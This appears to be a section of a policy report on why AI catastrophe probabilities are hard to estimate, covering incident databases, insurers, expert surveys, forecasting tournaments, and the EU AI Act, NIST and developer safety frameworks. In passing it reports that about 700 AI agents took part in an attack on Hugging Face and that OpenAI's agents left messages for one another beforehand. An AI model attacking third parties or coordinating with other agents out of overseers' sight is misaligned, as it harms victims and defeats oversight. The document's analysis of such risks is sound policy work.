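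Comparing the risk with a fixed limit is much harder. Suppose a regulator will not accept more than a 1% chance of damage above $1 billion. If the factors are independent, the chance is 0.13%, well within the limit, but a correlation of about 0.17 between them would push it over. Nobody has the data to tell a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.2 in this case, so the assessor could not honestly certify that the new AI model meets the limit.

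## Can incident records and expert opinion supply the missing probabilities?

The regulator in that example needs probabilities that neither benchmarks nor simulations can provide. An assessor might look for them in records of the harm AI has already done, in the terms on which insurers cover it, or in expert judgement.

### What incident databases count

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates much of this with software that searches the world's news for harm involving AI. It classifies an event as an "incident" if the event led to harm and as a "hazard" if it plausibly could have.

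Stanford University's AI Index found 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users to 300 million, so the number of incidents per ChatGPT user fell by almost half. That isn't a meaningful rate either, because the database also covers self-driving cars and faked videos made with other tools. The count depends on three quantities:

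recorded incidents = uses of AI × chance of harm per use × share of harmful events that reach the database

An assessor knows only how many incidents were reported. If people use AI three times as much and journalists become twice as likely to write about an AI accident, that number rises sixfold even though each use is no more dangerous than before.

Coverage is also uneven. Reporters write about it when a famous company's chatbot insults a customer, but not about harm that nobody traces to AI. Until Anthropic disclosed the harmful runs it found in its own transcripts, neither database could have listed them. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one event, although about 700 agents took part.

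Incident databases are more useful for completing a list of scenarios than for estimating their probabilities. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of harm can happen. An assessor who has considered only deliberate misuse could search the databases for accidents and add the ones that apply.

### Why a quiet record proves little

No AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed a million people. ChatGPT was released about four years ago, so if the rate of such disasters has been constant since then, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 a year. The record is therefore consistent with a chance as high as 53% of at least one in the coming year.

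If the rate rises with the models' capabilities, the record is worth less. Suppose the rate doubles every *D* years and has now reached *r* a year. The number of disasters to expect over the whole of the past is then *rD*/ln 2, and a record without one puts the upper limit on *r* at about

3 × ln 2 / D = 2.1 / D

If the rate of disasters doubles every year, the upper limit on the current rate is 2.1 a year, and if it doubles every four months, the limit is about 6 a year. A longer record without disasters would not lower either limit, because the rate in earlier years would have been too low for anyone to expect a disaster. Safeguards improve too, so the rate may not be rising, but an assessor who doesn't know whether it is rising can't get a useful limit from the absence of disasters.

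### What insurers' decisions reveal

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their behaviour may be better evidence than the opinions of people with no money at stake. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

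Other companies have moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Such a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, which an insurer can measure.

An insurer may exclude a risk because many claims could arrive at once, even if it doesn't expect large losses on average. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. The expected total is $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million, and the insurer can easily hold enough money to pay. If the companies all use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, as in the hospital example, the expected total is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill that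 could bankrupt the insurer. It would be rational to refuse the business even if the insurer knew that the probability was exactly 1%. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

The exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers worry about correlated losses and distrust their own estimates, but they don't give a probability. A premium would give more information, but only about losses that the insurer could survive to pay, so no premium can tell us much about the risk of civilisation ending.

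### A survey of 272 experts

For disasters on that scale, the main evidence is expert opinion. The largest recent study to compare AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

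The experts considered 24 types of risk, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as before. They also gave probabilities assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the averages for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

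| Risk | Carrying on as before | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | between 5 and 10% |

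The intervals cover only the chance variation from asking these experts rather than others like them. They would be just as narrow if all the experts made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 82%, the average is 10%, although none of them believes that. The experts in this study differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

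The study did not ask the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and a reader cannot simply calculate it from the 18 estimates. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and the risks were independent, the probability would be 85%. If the same events caused all of them, it might be little more than the highest single estimate, 21.5%. The study's categories also overlap. An AI model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two risks in the table.

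The definition of catastrophe is also open to interpretation. Americans reported about $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025, and five such years would exceed $100 billion. AI caused only part of that, but an expert who added up many small losses could reasonably give a much higher probability than one who imagined a single disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the threshold.

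MIT's web page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents the study as a guide to which risks matter most. A ranking may still be correct when the same error affects every estimate, but the top five risks in this one are nearly tied. They scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, and a different group of experts rated each one.

### How selection and wording change the answers

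People who study AI risk may have chosen the subject because it worries them. Saeri et al. are known to have invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered to take part. If worried experts were more willing to answer three rounds of questions, the averages would be too high, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would not correct them. Murray, Jackson, Casper and Bean are among the paper's many co-authors, so agreement between the survey and their own research is not independent confirmation.

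An experiment within an older survey shows that the wording of a question can change experts' estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others gave the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

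A further problem with surveys of the public is that people often answer in words rather than numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Politico asked 2,064 adults about the same danger in September 2026, and that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

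Either 37% or 63% of Politico's respondents were worried, depending on whether "moderate" counts as worried, so a commentator could report a fall or a rise since the YouGov survey. Neither comparison would mean much, because one person may call a 1% risk of extinction moderate and another may use the word for 30%. Politico also held its poll within days of widely reported warnings from current and former Anthropic employees.

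"AI risk" can also refer to different dangers. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) begins with the same warnings about extinction but introduces a poll of finance experts on whether investment in AI endangers the economy. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) reports some of the answers. Loretta Mester agreed that this investment endangers the economy, because a few indebted companies dominate the stock market. John Cochrane disagreed, arguing that the greatest dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as war. Steve Kaplan agreed but considered the risk worth taking. None of these answers is evidence about extinction. Kaplan's also shows that two people can accept the same risk estimate and want different policies.

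### Experts against superforecasters

Skilled forecasters have given much lower estimates of extinction risk from AI than AI experts have. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap hardly narrowed.

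The tournament also asked about AI catastrophes short of extinction, which it defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues report that its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the 10 to 20% in their own study. The definitions explain some of the gap, because 800 million deaths is a much higher threshold than the study's one million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

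In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked the short-term forecasts that could be judged by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters a 2.3% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with accurate short-term forecasts were as worried about extinction as the others.

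This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, since their advantage did not carry over to AI. But it is not good evidence for the experts' 3%, because a forecaster who was wrong about when an AI would solve Olympiad problems could still be right that humanity would survive such an AI.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that none works for extinction by AI.

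One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as Knight's fire insurers did, but extinction by AI has no reference class, or group of similar events to count. Someone could compare AI with earlier inventions, none of which ended humanity, or with the arrival of humans, which drove many other species extinct. The two comparisons give opposite answers, and no data can show which is right.

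Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for an asteroid impact that wipes out humanity, even though none has happened, because they can count asteroids, work out their orbits and study the craters left by smaller ones. No comparable theory connects an AI model's capabilities to human extinction.

That leaves the judgement of people with a well-calibrated record, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a record on ordinary questions is no evidence of skill with very rare events. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 20%, another puts it at 1%, and both initially seem equally likely to be right, then five years without a catastrophe raises the probability that the second expert was right from 50% to only 55%, by Bayes' theorem.

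The argument is strongest for extinction, because so much has to happen first. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also decline to estimate a probability in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They describe an illustrative path with six transitions, in which a dangerous process has real effects, spreads widely, defeats attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, overcomes efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left, and ends in a permanent loss. They point out that evidence for one transition is not evidence for the rest. For example, a dispersed population could survive even an unprecedented disaster.

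Reasonable people can reach very different estimates for the same path. An assessor who gives each transition an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, would put the whole path at 26%, while one who gives each a 20% chance would put it at about one in 16,000. A much smaller disagreement would produce the eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters, because the experts would only have to consider each transition 1.4 times as likely as the superforecasters do.

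Defenders of the estimates can again reply that a decision about a safeguard implies an estimate even if nobody gives a number. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a $1 billion safeguard would prevent one in ten such disasters. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A government that refuses to estimate the chance and doesn't buy the safeguard has acted as if the chance were below 1%.

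The government also doesn't need an exact figure. If all credible estimates lie between 2% and 20%, it should buy the safeguard, and if they lie between 0.01% and 0.5%, it should not. But if they range from 0.4% to 3%, about as wide as the gap in the tournament, the right decision is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that someone still has to decide which estimates are credible, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine.

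Each side has a point about a different use of the numbers. It is useful to work out that the decision depends on whether the probability of extinction is above or below 1%, because researchers then know what to look for. A survey average cannot show which it is. Assessors can do better with smaller catastrophes, such as a $100 billion cyberattack, because they can measure some of the steps and compare others with past attacks.

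### Inventing disasters and pricing them

A survey can produce probabilities only for the risks it lists. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central difficulty with advanced AI. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. Many possible harms from AI would be black swans, which analysts who rely on past experience will miss.

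Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and another team, of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the process starts again with new stories. The two teams should work independently, presumably so that writers do not become attached to the odds of their own stories. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because a vaguely imagined catastrophe may look much less likely once somebody has to describe each step leading to it.

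American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the south-west. These details let them work out which insured buildings and workers would be affected.

The calculation builds on a standard insurance formula. If *N* disasters happen in a year and disaster *i* costs Z_i, the total loss is

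X = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N

and, if the number of disasters and their costs are independent, the expected loss is the average number of disasters times their average cost. Suppose the AI incidents on record cost $10 million a year. The writers then describe a failure that would cost $2 billion, and the underwriters give it a chance of one in 200 a year. This adds another $10 million, so an assessor who used only the record would have missed half the expected loss. The mistake could go unnoticed for a long time, because there is a 90% chance that no such failure would occur in 20 years.

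The terrorism exercise supports only half of this proposal, because insurers estimated what the bomb would cost if it exploded, not how likely it was. Underwriters can estimate the cost of a described event from property values and medical bills, but they have no more data on the probability of a new kind of AI disaster than the experts in the Delphi study. Detail may even mislead them, because each added detail makes a story less likely, yet people may find it more convincing, as the answers to Grace and colleagues suggest. An underwriter would have to estimate the probability of any similar attack on any city, not just the specific bombing described.

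The proposal also can't show how many types of disaster nobody has imagined. The organisers could get a rough idea by having two teams of writers work separately and comparing their lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many they catch again. If one team describes 40 types of disaster, the other describes 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 58 of them, so about 42 are missing. If the teams had read the same books, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

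One way to test the underwriters could be to have them also estimate the probabilities of many smaller events, such as an AI agent that costs a company $5 million. Enough of these might happen within a year or two to show whether events that the underwriters call 10% likely occur about a tenth of the time. Good results would make their estimates for somewhat larger losses more credible. They would not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's objection as it applies to extinction, because nobody can collect a record of extinctions.

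## How do risk frameworks handle what they cannot measure?

Companies release AI models, and governments make rules for them, without reliable estimates of how likely a disaster is, so their risk frameworks have to rely on something else. The table compares four framework designs as they stood in December 2026.

| Framework | What takes the place of a probability | Who applies it | Position in December 2026 |
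|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A process for finding and managing risks | Any organisation that wants to | Voluntary; NIST is revising it |
| EU AI Act: classes of use | A list of uses that the law bans or regulates | Companies and national authorities | Bans apply; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: general-purpose models | A threshold of computing power, then the developer's own assessment | Developers and the EU's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
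| Developers' own frameworks | Levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards | The developer | Mostly voluntary, but signatories of the Code must have one |

### NIST's process

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, lists reasons why AI risks are hard to measure. Organisations depend on other companies' software and data, new risks emerge during use, and experts don't agree on metrics. Results can change over a system's life and can differ between the laboratory and real use. Some systems are inscrutable, and there may be no human baseline for comparison.

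NIST wrote this list before the release of GPT-4, and most of it still applies. It includes the evaluation gap, for example, but not agents that take long series of actions on their own.

NIST warns that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low. Its framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and where no law or industry rule sets a limit, each organisation should set a reasonable one. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same prescription agent, because one tolerates one serious error in 10,000 prescriptions and the other only one in a million. By the rule of three, the second hospital would need about three million prescriptions without a serious error to show that the agent meets its limit.

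The framework is firmer about catastrophic risks. If they are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. But an organisation that cannot estimate such a risk may not know whether it is present. NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate.

This design works best for breadth of use, because each organisation examines its own setting. It works less well when the harm falls on outsiders, because a developer that sets its own risk tolerance may accept a risk of cyberattacks that the victims would not.

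The revision may not help with measurement. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would not solve any of the listed measurement problems.

### Classes of use in the EU AI Act

The legislators who wrote the EU AI Act decided in advance which uses of AI are dangerous. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the Act's four classes. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It treats others as high-risk, including uses in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and providers of these systems must manage risks and show that they meet the Act's requirements. A third class carries only transparency duties, and the rest face no special rules.

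Some frameworks assign duties according to how a model is used, so a company that uses a model to rank job applicants has duties that a company using the same model to write advertisements does not. This approach suits a technology whose mistakes do far more harm in some workplaces than in others, and it spares the regulator from estimating the probability of harm for every product.

The provider of a high-risk system must estimate how likely harm is, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A system's risk class determines who must make this estimate but does not make it any easier.

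Someone also has to decide which class a system belongs to. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much a system actually influences a decision, so a recruitment tool can count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final choice. The CORA experiment supports this approach, since the assistant's wrong answers led physicians to abandon correct ones.

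Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were both late. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, even if employers come to rely on it much more.

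Two new bans in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system for this purpose, according to the law firm William Fry's summary, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). It also does so if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

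An inspector can apply this test without estimating a probability. If the inspector can repeatedly get the system to produce the material, that is most of the evidence, however rarely ordinary users ask for it. The test works because the prohibited output is itself the harm, so the inspector can observe it. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a model would lead to an epidemic.

### The computing-power threshold

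A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act's risk classes do not fit it. ChatGPT became popular while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and legislators added separate rules for such models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could have widespread effects across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Each of these is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

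C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just above.

The rule's practical advantage is that a developer can work out the number before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. But the number is a poor guide to danger. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that a model below the threshold could be dangerous if built into critical infrastructure, and that a model above it might pose no systemic risk.

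Computing power spent when a model is used weakens the threshold further. Producing one token takes roughly 2*N* operations, or 2 × 10^11 for the model in the example, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16. Bengio and colleagues report that the extra reasoning can bring large gains on complex problems. It does not change the training total of 9 × 10^24, so the presumption still does not apply.

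The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Carey notes that this standard rises whenever the best models improve, and that regulators can apply it properly only once they have evidence of what the model can do. The Commission can also change the threshold.

The threshold may also catch too many models. Carey puts the number of models above it in 2025 at about 25. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. A regulator with limited staff would then have to examine many ordinary models while missing a smaller one that reasons for longer. The threshold is best understood as a way to choose which models to examine first.

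### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has declined, but the Act binds all three. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* includes the warning that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

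The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's English text, requires much of what earlier sections described as missing. Signatories to the Code must model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The Code also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment".

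The Code allows risk estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of its own examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". This reflects the limits of the evidence, but verbal ratings like these make the reports hard to compare.

Signatories to the Code decide whether a risk is acceptable by defining risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and adding a safety margin. The margin must account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code mentions tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and safeguards that people get around. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

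A developer could calculate a safety margin. Suppose it requires stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, and expects further training and better software to lengthen a model's horizon as fast as the frontier advances. To stay safe for six months, it would have to act when the model's horizon reaches about 22 hours if horizons double every seven months, 14 hours if they double every four months, and 10 hours if they double every 89 days. The size of the margin therefore depends on the doubling time, which forecasters dispute.

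The Code contains something for each source of uncertainty, though each measure has a gap.

| Source | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Horizons can grow 2.8-fold in that time |
| Learning | "Open-ended testing" to find unexpected behaviours | Testers may not provoke the behaviour |
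| Autonomy | A report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cyber breach | The five days start only when the developer finds out |
| Breadth | An explanation of "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" | The developer may not know how customers use it |
| Human behaviour | Monitoring after release; studies of uplift are one suggested test | The developer chooses the methods |

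The gap for autonomy matters in practice. OpenAI linked its agents' activity to Hugging Face a week after the attack ended, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay.

The Code also partly fixes the computing-power threshold. A developer must update its report if a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code's examples include an "increase in inference compute", meaning the computing power used when the model runs. But this rule covers only models already under the strict rules, so the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could reason a hundred times longer without its developer having to update anything.

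Carey identifies a further gap between models and the systems companies build from them. The model's developer bears the duties on systemic risk. A company that builds an agent from the model mainly has transparency duties, unless its product belongs to a high-risk class. Yet harm may depend on the tools and permissions this company adds.

### Acting before there is proof

Capability thresholds first appeared in developers' own risk frameworks. In setting a threshold, a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares these frameworks with the Code and lists versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025.

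The promise replaces a question about harm with an easier one about ability, but tests often don't settle that one either. The novice trial in biology, for example, neither showed nor ruled out a doubling of the odds of success. The developer then has to decide what to do without a clear result.

Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. A developer that waits for proof would apply the safeguards only at a score above 96, where it can be 95% confident that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer that acts unless it can rule the danger out would apply them at any score above 64, so the two developers would treat any model scoring between 64 and 96 differently.

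If better tests halve the error, that range shrinks to between 72 and 88. The second policy also gives a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards a reason to test more thoroughly, whereas under the first policy poor tests make it easier to avoid safeguards altogether.

OpenAI has used the precautionary approach in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" one could open new routes. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in February 2026 as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

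Astra's release began two days later, so reaching the highest level did not keep the model off the market. It did restrict who could use the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the full version for a small group. Whether this was enough depends on how well the restrictions hold, which is a separate question from how capable the model is.

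Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model between two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model that has barely passed the lower level gets the same label as one that has almost reached the higher, so this result is less informative than it seems. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) shows how capable a model can be without crossing a threshold. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but wrote that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

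Precaution also has drawbacks. Filters that block attackers also block some defenders who want to test their own systems. If a developer classes every new model as High because it can't rule out the danger, the label no longer shows which models need the most attention. Capability levels leave out how many criminals use a model, how recklessly it acts as an agent and how many hospitals depend on it.

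### Anthropic's revised policy

A threshold restrains a developer only if crossing it has consequences. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps (plans for future safeguards) and on Risk Reports such as the one METR reviewed.

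The stated concern was competition. Suppose five equally advanced companies each contribute equally to the risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses, it removes at most a fifth of the risk, and less if its customers and researchers move to the other four. It also loses influence over how the others behave. If the company is more careful than its rivals, its pause could increase the risk.

Critics can reply that the new condition fails in a close race, when no company has a significant lead and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If all five companies reason the same way, none of them pauses, although all five might prefer a pause that included everyone. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Transformer reported the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

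The old promise also had weaknesses, because it depended on Anthropic's judgement of what counted as adequate and the company could change it, which it did. A Risk Report at least gives outsiders an argument to examine, and METR used one to challenge Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up the company's research. But a report can describe a risk without requiring anyone to reduce it.

The Code is stricter on this point. Signatories, including Anthropic, "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and the Code has no exception for a company without a lead. Each signatory still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the practical difference depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge those criteria.

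### Who holds the evidence?

A developer holds most of the evidence that a regulator needs to challenge its criteria, including the model, the failed tests, the training records and the users' conversations. Touzet and colleagues count this information asymmetry among the causes of uncertainty about AI risk. It differs from the other causes because the developer already knows part of the answer.

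Under the Code, the AI Office receives each model report without redactions, except those required by national security laws. The public gets much less, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five may be too few to expose a bad test. In the DeceptionBench benchmark, 18% of the scenarios lacked information needed for scoring. Five random scenarios would include at least one of these 63% of the time, and it would take 16 to raise the chance to 95%.

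The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

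Legal powers are of limited use without people to exercise them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Those who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. They had also recommended a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because doing so was "nobody's job".

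Independent evaluators can do some of the risk assessment. The Code requires signatories to give them free access to a model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). An evaluator there could see warnings that never reach a finished report, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. How much this helps the public will depend on whether the company can choose, dismiss or silence the evaluator.

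Illinois has adopted a law requiring audits of AI developers. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can find a skipped test or a missing safeguard, but could pass a company with a weak framework every year. Judging whether the framework itself is good enough is much harder, because the auditor would have to assess its thresholds and tests, and experts have no agreed standard for them.

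In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce safety cases, when it was also calling for mandatory national rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. For the hospital's prescription agent, the main claim might be that the agent will not cause a fatal overdose. One supporting claim could be that the agent cannot prescribe above a fixed dose, backed by software tests. Another could be that a pharmacist catches the remaining errors, backed by tests in which errors are planted for the pharmacist to find.

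A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company that has the information, and it lets a critic attack a particular step. If the pharmacist sees 400 prescriptions a day and misses half the planted errors, that part of the argument fails. But Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. They argue that a risk model should supply the evidence for a safety case, and that one cannot replace the other. The developer also writes the argument in its own favour, so a regulator needs enough staff and access to look for what the argument leaves out.

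### Do risk-based rules need measurable risks?

Fry objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, much like those Knight described, rather than the calculable risks that such rules assume. If Fry is right, sorting AI systems into levels of risk makes a political choice look like a measurement. Fry adds that such choices tend to reflect existing ideas about whose interests matter most.

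Carey argues that "systemic risk" in the EU's rules on general-purpose models is a substitute for uncertainty, and that the Act leaves it largely to developers to decide what the term covers. Developers may favour risks they can model and quantify. In a draft of the Code, threats to fundamental rights were only an optional category. Carey also cites EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which aimed to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned these rules because catching the largest fish left smaller ones to breed. A mistaken theory is more likely to be written into law when the science is young.

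Carey considers regulation essential, and Fry suggests using several regulatory instruments and adjusting them as evidence arrives.

The best defence of these frameworks is that they only partly depend on probabilities. Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in every specified case. The EU's bans are deterministic, as is a rule that an agent's account must not allow it to delete a hospital's records.

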